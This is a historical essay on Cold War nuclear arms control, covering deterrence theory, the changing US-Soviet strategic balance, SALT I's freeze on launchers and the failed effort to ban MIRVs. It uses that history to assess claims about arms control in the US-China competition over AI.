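# Can Negotiation Manage a Changing Military Balance? Cold War Arms Control and the AI Competition

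## What is a deterrence balance, and how did it change during the Cold War?

The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world had built about 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian, and that the world's arsenals peaked in 1986 at more than 70,000. For much of that time the two governments also negotiated over the weapons. They banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972 and agreed to deep cuts in 1991, but they kept building weapons between these agreements.

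Commentators on artificial intelligence often compare the competition between the United States and China to the Cold War nuclear competition, and ask whether the two countries could negotiate limits in the same way. In May 2024, Jordan Schneider objected in *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, published in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, that few of these commentators seemed to have read much of the history. According to Schneider, the usual story is that the superpowers settled into a stable state of mutually assured destruction after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Schneider, relying on the historian Hal Brands, argues that the balance kept shifting until the end of the Cold War. This reading is mostly right, but some of its details are wrong in ways that matter.

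### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterring a rival means keeping it from attacking by threatening consequences. Two rivals have a deterrence balance when their forces make each expect to lose more than it would gain by attacking. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) quotes the standard that President John F. Kennedy set in his 1961 budget message. Enough American forces had to "survive a first strike", get through the attacker's defences and inflict "unacceptable loss", and the enemy had to know that they could.

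Strategists call forces of that kind a second-strike capability. In his 1958 paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter complained that Americans equated security with matching Soviet bombers or rockets. But one old atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. A country could therefore own a large arsenal and still be unable to retaliate. A comment on the paper in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, agreed and concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal", a standard that two rivals can hardly both meet at once.

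Counterforce is the ability to destroy the other side's weapons, as opposed to its cities. Parity is rough equality of forces, which is different from deterrence. Equal forces deter badly if both sit exposed on a few airfields, and a small force hidden at sea may deter a much larger one.

### Why an advantage in striking first is dangerous

In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin explained how two governments that both wanted peace could still start a nuclear war. *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the US-Soviet arms talks of the 1980s, retraces their argument. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, but if it was coming anyway, the side that struck first would gain "an enormous advantage" by destroying many of the other's weapons. Each side therefore had a reason to keep its forces ready to go first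 or, failing that, to be "a close second". In a crisis, each would mistake the other's readiness for preparation to attack, and might strike first because of it.

A little arithmetic makes the mechanism plainer. Say a government expects damage S if the rival strikes first, and a smaller damage F if it strikes first itself, because its own attack would destroy part of the retaliation. If it puts the chance that the rival is about to attack at p, then waiting costs p × S on average and striking costs F. Striking looks better once p is larger than F/S. Where going first would cut the damage from 100 to 20, a one-in-five fear of attack is enough. Where it would cut the damage only from 100 to 95, the government would have to be 95 percent sure. The rival does the same sum and knows that its opponent is doing it, which pushes up p on both sides. (Real governments weigh much else, of course, and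 may recoil from starting a nuclear war whatever the sum comes to.)

A first-strike advantage is dangerous even when both sides have it, and a government can make itself less safe by increasing its own advantage. Schelling and Halperin called a situation stable when "the incentives on both sides to initiate war are outweighed by the disincentives", and when shocks and false alarms would not easily upset it. Later writers divide strategic stability into crisis stability, meaning little incentive to strike first when tension is high, and arms-race stability, meaning little incentive to race for new weapons.

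The remedy is to bring F close to S by protecting both sides' retaliatory forces. By this logic, very accurate missiles are dangerous because they can hit other missiles. Missile defences are dangerous too, because they might stop the retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its force. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, added that weapons able to hurt civilians but unable to hit the enemy's strategic forces make better deterrents than supposedly more humane weapons, because they give neither side an incentive to strike first.

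These writers distinguished arms control from disarmament. *The Future of Arms Control*, published in 1961, describes arms control as an extension of strategy towards "collaboration with potential enemies", meant to make war less likely, limit it if it came, and reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it. It could mean fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones, and Schelling pointed out that it could cost more money than it saved. It did not require trust, or even a treaty. When Schelling wrote, both superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without signing an agreement, each presumably because the other had, and he counted this as arms control.

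He also warned that any agreement based on a judgement about which weapons are stabilising is open to "rapid obsolescence", because the facts behind the judgement change. A satellite that both sides welcome for the warning it gives may prove a year later to be an excellent targeting aid for a surprise attack. A ban on accurate guidance might rule out the mobile missiles that would have been hardest to destroy.

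### How the balance moved, 1945–1991

The figures below come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, in which Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, compiled year-by-year estimates of both sides' strategic forces. Strategic forces are roughly those with the range to strike the other side's homeland. "Missile launchers" here includes both launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and missile tubes on submarines.

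| End of year | US missile launchers | US bombers | US strategic warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet bombers | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0 | 1,470 | 2,123 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| 1962 | 347 | 1,306 | 3,451 | 102 | 133 | 481 |
| 1970 | 1,710 | 390 | 5,239 | 1,678 | 157 | 2,216 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 376 | 10,608 | 2,388 | 157 | 7,480 |
| 1989 | 1,592 | 311 | 12,477 | 2,305 | 162 | 11,320 |

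In 1945, before the table begins, the United States had six nuclear weapons. By 1949 it had 235, according to Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. There was no nuclear balance in those years because only one side could carry out a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists one Soviet weapon for that year and five for the next. Mutual vulnerability came later still. The first long-range Soviet bombers in Norris and Cochran's tables are the 22 listed for 1956.

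The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which made intercontinental missiles economical, as Schelling noted. A missile that lands a mile or two off target is a poor way to deliver an ordinary atomic bomb, but a hydrogen bomb is powerful enough to destroy the target anyway. President Dwight Eisenhower meanwhile adopted the New Look, a policy that relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to limit spending on conventional forces.

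In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which raised fears that Soviet rockets would soon threaten American cities. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but Norris and Cochran count four Soviet ICBMs and twelve American ones at the end of that year.

Kennedy replaced the New Look with Flexible Response. His administration rebuilt conventional forces, so that a president facing a small war would have options besides nuclear attack or retreat, and looked for more limited ways to use nuclear weapons. In 1962, Moscow sent missiles to Cuba. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary of figures from the historian Raymond Garthoff and Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, reports that these missiles doubled the Soviet missile force and gave it a theoretical ability to destroy 80 to 85 percent of American strategic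 weapons in a first strike. Much of the effect came from the missiles' location. Even after such a strike, the surviving American weapons could have destroyed the Soviet Union.

The lopsided figures for 1962 can also mislead because American superiority lost most of its military use well before it disappeared. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that by August 1963 Kennedy had realised that an American first strike could no longer meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. In the terms used above, F had come close to S while the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Kennedy still invoked American superiority, and told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that it had helped the United States get its way over Cuba.

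Under President Lyndon Johnson, McNamara judged American forces by whether they could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society, a standard known as assured destruction. Soviet leaders never fully accepted this reasoning. When McNamara urged Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 to forgo a race in missile defences, Kosygin replied, according to ChinaTalk, that defence was moral and aggression immoral. The Soviet Union also kept building missile launchers, and by 1970 it had almost as many as the United States, which had stopped adding them in 1967. Real negotiation over long-range weapons began around then.

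Parity in launchers did not mean parity in warheads. In 1970 the United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and it was starting to fit its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. Over the next ten years, the number of American launchers barely changed, while the number of American strategic warheads doubled.

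In the late 1970s American planners also turned to precision-guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft that were hard to detect on radar. They planned to use these in a conventional war in central Europe, to destroy Soviet tank columns and strike deep behind the front. But the programmes also affected the nuclear balance, because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to make up for the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. Stronger conventional forces would make NATO less dependent on that threat.

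Ronald Reagan's buildup in the 1980s hardly shows in a count of delivery vehicles, since the number of American missile launchers and bombers fell from 2,022 in 1980 to 1,903 in 1989. But Norris and Cochran estimate that over roughly the same years, the number of American strategic weapons on alert, ready to go within minutes, rose by more than 2,100 to about 7,250, with the largest increase in weapons carried by bombers. Reagan also revived plans for a national missile defence with the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet planners had to consider that more accurate American missiles might destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, and that the shield, if built, might stop what was left.

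### Capability, economics and doctrine

These changes had several distinct causes, including capability, economics, and doctrine. Capability is what the weapons can do. Economics is what each side can afford and what it would rather not pay for. Doctrine is what a government plans to do with its weapons.

The replacement of bombers by missiles is the clearest case of changing capability, and it weakened one part of the balance while strengthening another. At the end of 1958 the United States had 1,620 strategic bombers and no long-range missiles. Twelve years later it had 390 bombers and 1,710 missile launchers, an increase of less than a third in the total. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, its crew can turn back, and it is easy to hit on the ground. An ICBM arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. Missiles made a surprise attack on airfields more practical and, as Schelling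 put it, "inhumanly compressed" the time for decision. But missiles on submarines are very hard to find, so they gave both sides a better second strike than bombers ever had.

Schelling recalled that a few years before 1960, many people expected missiles in underground silos to be simple, sturdy and hard to destroy. By the time he wrote, many feared that greater accuracy and larger warheads had made the missiles of the day better for a first strike than for a second.

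Eisenhower's New Look policy shows how economics shaped the deterrence balance. Conventional forces large enough to meet the Soviet Union wherever it might attack would have been very expensive, so Eisenhower chose instead to threaten nuclear retaliation, which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said would come "by means and at places of our choosing". According to CNDP India, the American stockpile grew from 1,436 weapons in 1953 to 20,434 in 1960. Soviet behaviour alone would not explain an increase of that size, which also came from the effort to save money on conventional forces.

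Economic pressure later pushed the Soviet Union in the other direction, toward arms control. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev understood that the buildup of the 1970s and 1980s was bankrupting the economy, and saw arms agreements as one way to reduce the burden. Historians still argue over how much credit Reagan deserves for ending the Cold War, but cost is part of the explanation either way. Brands, as ChinaTalk summarises him, says Reagan raised spending and opened new areas of competition to push Moscow to breaking point. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's account credits Gorbachev instead, and rejects the idea that American firmness or missile defence ended the Cold War.

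Doctrine could change while the weapons stayed much the same. In 1962 McNamara announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at Soviet military forces and try to spare cities, in the hope that Moscow would do likewise. This policy, known as "no cities", gave Moscow a reason to fear a first strike, because missiles are best attacked before they leave their silos, and a government that plans to attack them therefore has a reason to go first. The Johnson administration dropped "no cities" in favour of assured destruction. The Minuteman missiles in their silos and the Polaris missiles at sea could serve either policy, so Soviet leaders could not have worked out which one was in force from the number of missiles.

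President Richard Nixon then tried to gain more leverage without new weapons by seeming readier to use the existing arsenal, the so-called madman strategy.

### What a count on one date leaves out

In 1980 the United States had a moderate lead in strategic warheads, with about 10,600 to the Soviet Union's roughly 7,500, but the two countries based them differently. *Negotiating Primacy* cites an American estimate that the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 percent on submarines, while the United States had 24 percent on ICBMs and 50 percent on submarines. Norris and Cochran's tables give somewhat different shares but show the same contrast. Most Soviet warheads therefore sat on missiles in fixed silos whose positions American planners knew, while half of the American ones were hidden at sea. An American counterforce attack could have reached a far larger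 share of the Soviet force than a Soviet attack could have reached of the American one. Soviet forces were also less ready, with only 15 to 20 percent of missile submarines at sea at any time and no bombers on alert.

Nuclear forces could improve in quality without growing in number. Between December 1979 and February 1983, the Air Force refitted 300 Minuteman III missiles with a more powerful warhead, without increasing the number of launchers or warheads. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, give the new warhead's yield as 335 kilotons and the old one's as 170, with up to three warheads on each missile before and after.

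Missile counts leave out economics for a different reason. A count gives the number of missiles a country has at one time, but what the country can afford shows up in how fast that number grows. At the end of 1966 the United States had 1,004 ICBMs and the Soviet Union 333. A negotiator with only those figures would have seen a comfortable three-to-one lead. Four years later the Soviet Union was ahead, 1,361 to 1,054. A list of missiles also reveals little about doctrine, as the "no cities" episode showed.

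Whether the American arsenal grew or shrank also depends on which weapons one counts. The whole stockpile, including short-range weapons and reserves, peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010). Norris and Cochran put strategic warheads that year at 5,330, and that number more than doubled by 1987. Sources disagree even about strategic warheads. The Pentagon's published figure for the start of 1981 was 9,000 American warheads, about 1,600 below Norris and Cochran's estimate for the day before, partly because the Pentagon left out many bomber weapons.

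### Schneider's essay and the historians

Schneider uses this history to argue that AI will bring swings at least as dramatic in much less time. The history is broadly accurate, but some of the details don't hold up.

According to ChinaTalk's essay, the American nuclear monopoly lasted for the first five years of the Cold War, but it lasted four years from the first bomb. The essay credits the Johnson administration with starting to negotiate test bans, but the Soviet Union had proposed a separate test ban in 1955, Eisenhower had tried hard to conclude one, and Kennedy signed the treaty before Johnson took office. The essay also attributes the end of the New Look to Sputnik and Nikita Khrushchev's nuclear buildup, but the policy changed when a new president took office. A year after Sputnik's launch, Wohlstetter (1958) found in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the shock had "almost dissipated",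 leaving a slight increase in bomber and missile production and some enthusiasm for space travel.

Correcting two other errors in Schneider's essay strengthens its case. The essay describes Kennedy as responding to "increasing parity" between the superpowers, but they were not close to parity in 1962. The United States had about seven times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union by Norris and Cochran's estimates, and some twenty times as many by the Garthoff and McNamara figures. The use Kennedy could make of that lead had changed. The essay also says that treaties had limited "raw nuke numbers" by the 1980s, so that American quality counted for more. But the 1972 agreement limited launchers, and American strategic warheads rose from 7,873 at the end of that year to 10,608 at the end of 1980. The balance therefore changed both when the two sides' warhead numbers were far apart and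 when a treaty limited launchers.

The argument is weaker when extended to AI. ChinaTalk contrasts the Cold War, when a new capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield, with the present, when AI companies produce new capabilities every few months. A decade is a fair figure for remaking a whole force, since the Soviet Union went from 4 ICBMs in 1960 to 1,361 in 1970. But some responses came faster. The Soviet Union fielded its first MIRVed ICBM in 1974, four years after the United States, though it needed eight years to match the American MIRVs at sea. More importantly, ChinaTalk is comparing the time it takes to put a weapon into service with the time between commercial software releases. An army that wants to use a new AI model still has to test it, buy it, connect it to its other systems and train people to work with it. AI may well upset a military balance faster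 than missiles did, but we cannot infer how much faster from the release dates of models.

### The main agreements, 1963–1991

The list draws on the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account and on Cameron.

- **1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty:** no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans or space; underground tests continued.
- **1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty:** members without nuclear weapons undertook not to acquire them; in force from March 1970.
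- **1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty:** no nationwide missile defences, and at most two defended sites for each side.
- **1972, Interim Agreement:** a freeze on launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles; with the ABM Treaty it made up SALT I, the result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.
- **1979, SALT II:** equal ceilings for both sides, heavy bombers included; never ratified, though the Reagan administration kept to its limits until 1986.
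- **1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty:** the elimination of both sides' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.
- **1991, Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I):** the first major cuts in both strategic delivery vehicles and warheads; ratified in 1994.

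## What happened when SALT I froze missile launchers but not warheads?

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the ABM Treaty on missile defences. Both countries promised to stop adding long-range missile launchers for five years. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides' warhead totals kept rising. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, blames Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for choosing not to seek a ban on MIRVs. American records support this, but it is much less clear whether Moscow would have accepted a ban.

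### Why launchers, and how many?

The negotiators counted launchers because each side could photograph the other's by satellite without permission. Silos are large, fixed and slow to build, and missile submarines have to sit in a shipyard while workers fit them out. Satellites cannot see the warheads inside a missile's nose. Counting those would have required inspections at the silos, which the Soviet Union rejected as too intrusive.

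The Interim Agreement (1972) relies on "national technical means of verification", the diplomatic term for satellites, radars and other ways of monitoring a country from outside its borders. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

Article I of the agreement barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. The agreement set no number for land-based missiles. The numbers for submarines are in a protocol.

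| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, existing or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The ICBM figures come from *SALT II*, the Pentagon history published by the OSD Historical Office. Secondary accounts differ on several of these numbers. The Pentagon history gives the United States 744 submarine launchers, while the protocol has 710. Kieninger gives the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and treats 656 and 740 as the American and Soviet ceilings on submarine launchers, but those were starting points. A country could go above them only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, which kept the total at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

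The freeze did not cover bombers or mobile missiles, and Article IV expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace what they had. New silos could exceed the old ones by 10 to 15 percent in their "dimensions", and a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 50 percent more volume. The agreement also barred converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the delegations never agreed on what a heavy missile was, so the Americans relied on a statement of their own, which the Soviet side had not accepted.

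Washington accepted the lower numbers because it had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and had no programme to add more, while the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. The Soviet delegation justified its extra submarines differently, arguing that they only partly made up for those of America's NATO allies and for American submarine bases abroad. The American delegation rejected this argument.

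This was hard to explain at home. Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, expected most Americans to ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office listed the likely complaint that "nothing has been done to reduce the offensive threats we face". Supporters mostly defended the agreement as a first step. In testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a critic called their case "basically promissory" because it depended on better agreements to come.

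The agreement's five-year term fitted that defence. When the State Department (1972) sent the text to Nixon, it described the agreement as "limited in scope and time". The agreement came into force on 3 October 1972, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned that if five years passed without a fuller agreement on offensive weapons, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty as well.

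### What three warheads do to the arithmetic

Suppose each side has 1,000 silos with one missile in each, and a warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one side fires 500 single-warhead missiles at 500 enemy silos, it uses 500 missiles to destroy 400. The attacker then has 500 missiles left, and its rival has 600.

If each of the 500 missiles carries three warheads, the attacker has 1,500 warheads, enough to send two at each of 500 silos and one at each of the other 500. A silo survives two warheads with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about 20 of the first 500 survive, along with about 100 of the rest. The victim is left with about 120 missiles against the attacker's 500. Neither side has built a new launcher, so a satellite count of silos before the attack would have shown no change.

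Each attacking missile destroyed 0.8 enemy missiles in the first case and 1.76 in the second. When each attacking missile destroys more than one enemy missile, the side that attacks first improves its relative position. Schelling and Halperin described this danger in 1961. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later called a MIRVed missile in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

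Schelling also pointed out that a cap on launchers is a cap on targets. A government that fears 1,500 warheads could normally dig more silos. Suppose it adds 1,000 empty ones that look the same from above as the 1,000 holding missiles. The attacker now has 2,000 silos to hit with 1,500 warheads and destroys about 600 missiles instead of 880, so 400 survive instead of 120. The freeze ruled this out because it banned additional silos.

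Moving missiles on trucks or trains was another way to protect them. SALT I did not forbid this, but the American delegation said it would consider mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The number of targets therefore stayed fixed while MIRVs multiplied the warheads that could hit them.

Such an attack would have been harder than the example suggests, because missiles can fail and the victim might launch its own before the warheads land. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) thought in 1972 that a Soviet strike on America's Minuteman ICBMs would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Analysts on Kissinger's staff added that even if it succeeded, American submarines could still retaliate.

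Civilian officials in the Pentagon worried more narrowly about losing Minuteman, the force that could destroy Soviet silos quickly. Without it, a president might be able to retaliate only against Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones.

### The fight over a ban, 1969–70

President Johnson approved MIRV development in January 1965, largely as insurance against Soviet missile defences, which several warheads could overwhelm more easily than one. The first test flight took place on 16 August 1968. In July, American intelligence agencies had explained that the timing of any ban would matter because they could detect flight tests but could not tell MIRVed missiles from ordinary ones once deployed.

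A ban that each side could check from outside therefore had to come before either had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVed Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings that summer and devoted a section of its report to the "point of no return".

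Smith, who was also director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted a ban. His proposal, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen launchers, missile defences and improvements such as MIRVs together. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* show officials arguing over it in June 1969, in a meeting chaired by Kissinger. Smith cited an estimate that 79 percent of American ICBMs would survive a first strike in 1978 under his freeze. He believed that 44 percent would survive without any agreement.

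General Royal Allison, representing the Joint Chiefs, objected that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that controlling technology "is what arms control is all about" and that the 1963 test ban had already done it.

They also disagreed about cheating. The CIA's representative thought the full freeze would be the easiest option to police, since almost any test or construction would be suspicious. Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff considered this a drawback, because Washington would worry about all such activity but could not respond with a programme of its own without breaking the agreement.

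Smith gave his best-known argument at another meeting, on 17 July. If an agreement leaves some weapons open, he said, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and you may fool yourself into thinking you have accomplished something. According to minutes from the Office of the Historian, he also said that even a limited agreement would give Moscow the recognition of parity it wanted, and that the United States should get more in return than a freeze on ICBMs.

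At the same meeting, the CIA's representative reported general agreement that the United States could not verify a ban on MIRV deployment by itself. When Kissinger asked whether a ban on testing would need inspectors too, Allison said that several systems needed inspection. But John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, recalled that earlier administrations had been reluctant when they studied what inspection they would accept on American soil, and had not had to decide because the Soviets refused inspection.

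The Pentagon had a serious case for MIRVs that went beyond verification. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, later argued that they were a cheap way to have more warheads survive a Soviet attack and get through Soviet defences, at a time when Congress was hostile to military spending. Kissinger called them "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". Even so, Laird had acknowledged in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest, though he had changed his mind by September.

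Nixon hardly wavered, telling Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to hold firm. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki the next month, he did not let Smith's delegation raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

Some officials still favoured a MIRV ban. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memo of 13 March, argued that a ban combined with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best, though the government need not commit itself before the talks moved to Vienna in April. Two weeks later, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* asked for four negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs. On 9 April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Senator Edward Brooke's resolution urging an immediate suspension of new strategic deployments.

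The two governments finally put offers on the table in April 1970.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | Allow |
| Production | Allow | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

Each offer favored the side that made it. The United States was close to finishing its tests, so a test ban would have hurt mainly the Soviet Union, while continued production would have let Washington stockpile MIRVs in case the agreement collapsed. The Soviet offer would have let Moscow catch up on testing while banning production and deployment, a ban that nobody could check from outside. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the demand for inspectors to make sure Moscow refused. McCloy complained to Nixon in June that the demand left the United States open to the charge of making an unreasonable proposal. His committee, like Kissinger's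 own scientific advisers, believed that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors.

The United States completed its tests that summer. After that, Moscow would no longer consider a ban on flight tests, which would have left the United States with a working system and the Soviet Union with none.

### The American lead after 1972

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the agreement. Haig explained that the 1,710 American missiles it permitted came to about 5,900 warheads because of MIRVs, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. (Norris and Cochran's higher American figure for that year, 7,873, includes bombs on aircraft.) The same month, Kissinger told senators he was confident that the American lead in warheads would last for the length of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He said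 the freeze had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deployed them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. According to some intelligence projections, it might have as many as 14,000 on ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s.

Kieninger takes all this as proof that Kissinger's confidence was misplaced, and writes that the MIRV decision gave Moscow the chance to overtake the United States. But Kissinger was right on a simple count of warheads. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States still had more in 1980, three years after the agreement was due to expire, and again in 1989. The projection of 14,000 was also far too high, since the whole Soviet strategic force, including submarines and bombers, had 11,320 warheads in 1989.

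Kissinger's forecast did not account for where the Soviet warheads would go. Soviet ICBMs had far more throw weight, the payload a missile can lift, so each could carry more or larger warheads. In June 1969, a memo had warned Kissinger that 400 of the large SS-9 missiles might one day deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against Minuteman silos. At the odds in the silo example, about seven silos in 1,000 would survive such an attack. The American lead of several thousand warheads, many of them on submarine missiles too inaccurate to hit silos, did not protect Minuteman.

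Kissinger soon came round to the danger. He told a colleague in March 1973 that it would not help even to have as many MIRVs as the Soviet Union, because that "just makes it a first strike world again". Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon that spring set out three ways to limit them:

- a total freeze, under which the Soviet Union would get no MIRVs, and the United States would stop adding its own and give up its planned Trident submarine missile;
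- a ban on MIRVs for heavy ICBMs, with equal numbers on light ones;
- a freeze on MIRVed ICBMs alone, which would leave the Soviet Union with none while the United States kept its own.

Kissinger took the last of these to Brezhnev in May, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". He tried again in March 1974, offering to let Moscow keep more missiles overall if the United States could have more MIRVed ones, but Brezhnev insisted on equal limits.

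Not all of Kissinger's colleagues thought a lead in MIRVs was worth bargaining for. When he raised the same trade over breakfast at the Pentagon that August, the new secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, told him that "MIRV's are a lot of crap". He argued that more MIRVs would not help if the missiles lacked the accuracy and throw weight to destroy silos. By then the United States had little left to trade. Its best bargaining chip had been that it had tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, and it lost that chip by refusing to bargain with it in 1969.

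### Counting MIRVed missiles at Vladivostok

Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a framework for the next treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974. Until the end of 1985, each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed systems. The Ford Library's copy of the joint statement mentions only "a certain agreed aggregate number" of missiles and bombers, and another for missiles with MIRVs. The numbers appear in a separate aide-mémoire, which a 2021 Aerospace Corporation history of the talks summarises.

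*Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law review article by Firmage and Henry, describes a rule for counting MIRVed missiles without opening them. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried. This made flight tests useful again because they could show which missiles to count, although they could no longer prevent MIRVs. The rule errs toward overcounting, so a government that kept single warheads on a MIRV-tested type of missile would waste part of its allowance.

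SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could replace its existing silo missiles, which carried 1,410 warheads, with larger ones carrying 6,700 or more and stay within the limits. They proposed limiting all missile tests to slow further improvements, and phasing out land-based missiles in favour of submarines. Removing the silo missiles would eliminate both the best weapons for a first strike and their targets.

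Ford went into the 1976 election without having turned the Vladivostok framework into a treaty. The two sides could not agree whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles, and American critics objected that the framework did not address the Soviet lead in throw weight. The 1979 SALT II treaty adopted the idea of a separate limit on MIRVed missiles.

### Was it an avoidable mistake?

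After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), thinks this lacked candour, and the documents support him. The memo about 3,200 warheads was addressed to Kissinger. He and Nixon had heard the argument against MIRVs many times and decided that going without them was worse. If they were wrong, they misjudged the choice despite knowing the relevant facts.

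A ban on flight tests also appears to have been verifiable, at least until the summer of 1970. The CIA, McCloy's committee and Kissinger's scientists all thought so, and the Joint Chiefs were the main dissenters. But the United States had already flown some tests, and satellites could not show how much it had learned from them. Soviet leaders would have had to trust that, after several successful flights, the United States could not build the system anyway. The American offer still allowed production, which would have made that harder to believe.

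The case that a ban was negotiable is the weakest part of the argument. Kieninger works from American sources and admits that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted "Stop Where We Are", because Nixon never let Smith propose it. One encouraging sign is that Smith heard in July 1969 that Soviet officials were saying a MIRV test ban could come quickly, though he dismissed this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat".

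Other evidence suggests that Moscow wanted to be able to develop MIRVs. The CIA had found the first traces of a Soviet MIRV programme by June 1969. The Soviet delegation said nothing about MIRVs at Helsinki, and its April 1970 offer protected the Soviet right to test them. Moscow proposed a separate deal on missile defences that December partly so that it could carry on modernising its missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Krepon thinks that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and designed their proposals to be incompatible.

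William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger at the time, took a middle position. He called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a ban and sharp limits on missile defences past the Pentagon, and then persuaded Moscow to accept them. His doubt seems about right for the whole package, but it is a weaker excuse for not trying in early 1969, when a test moratorium would have delayed Washington by some months and forced the Soviet Union to reveal its intentions.

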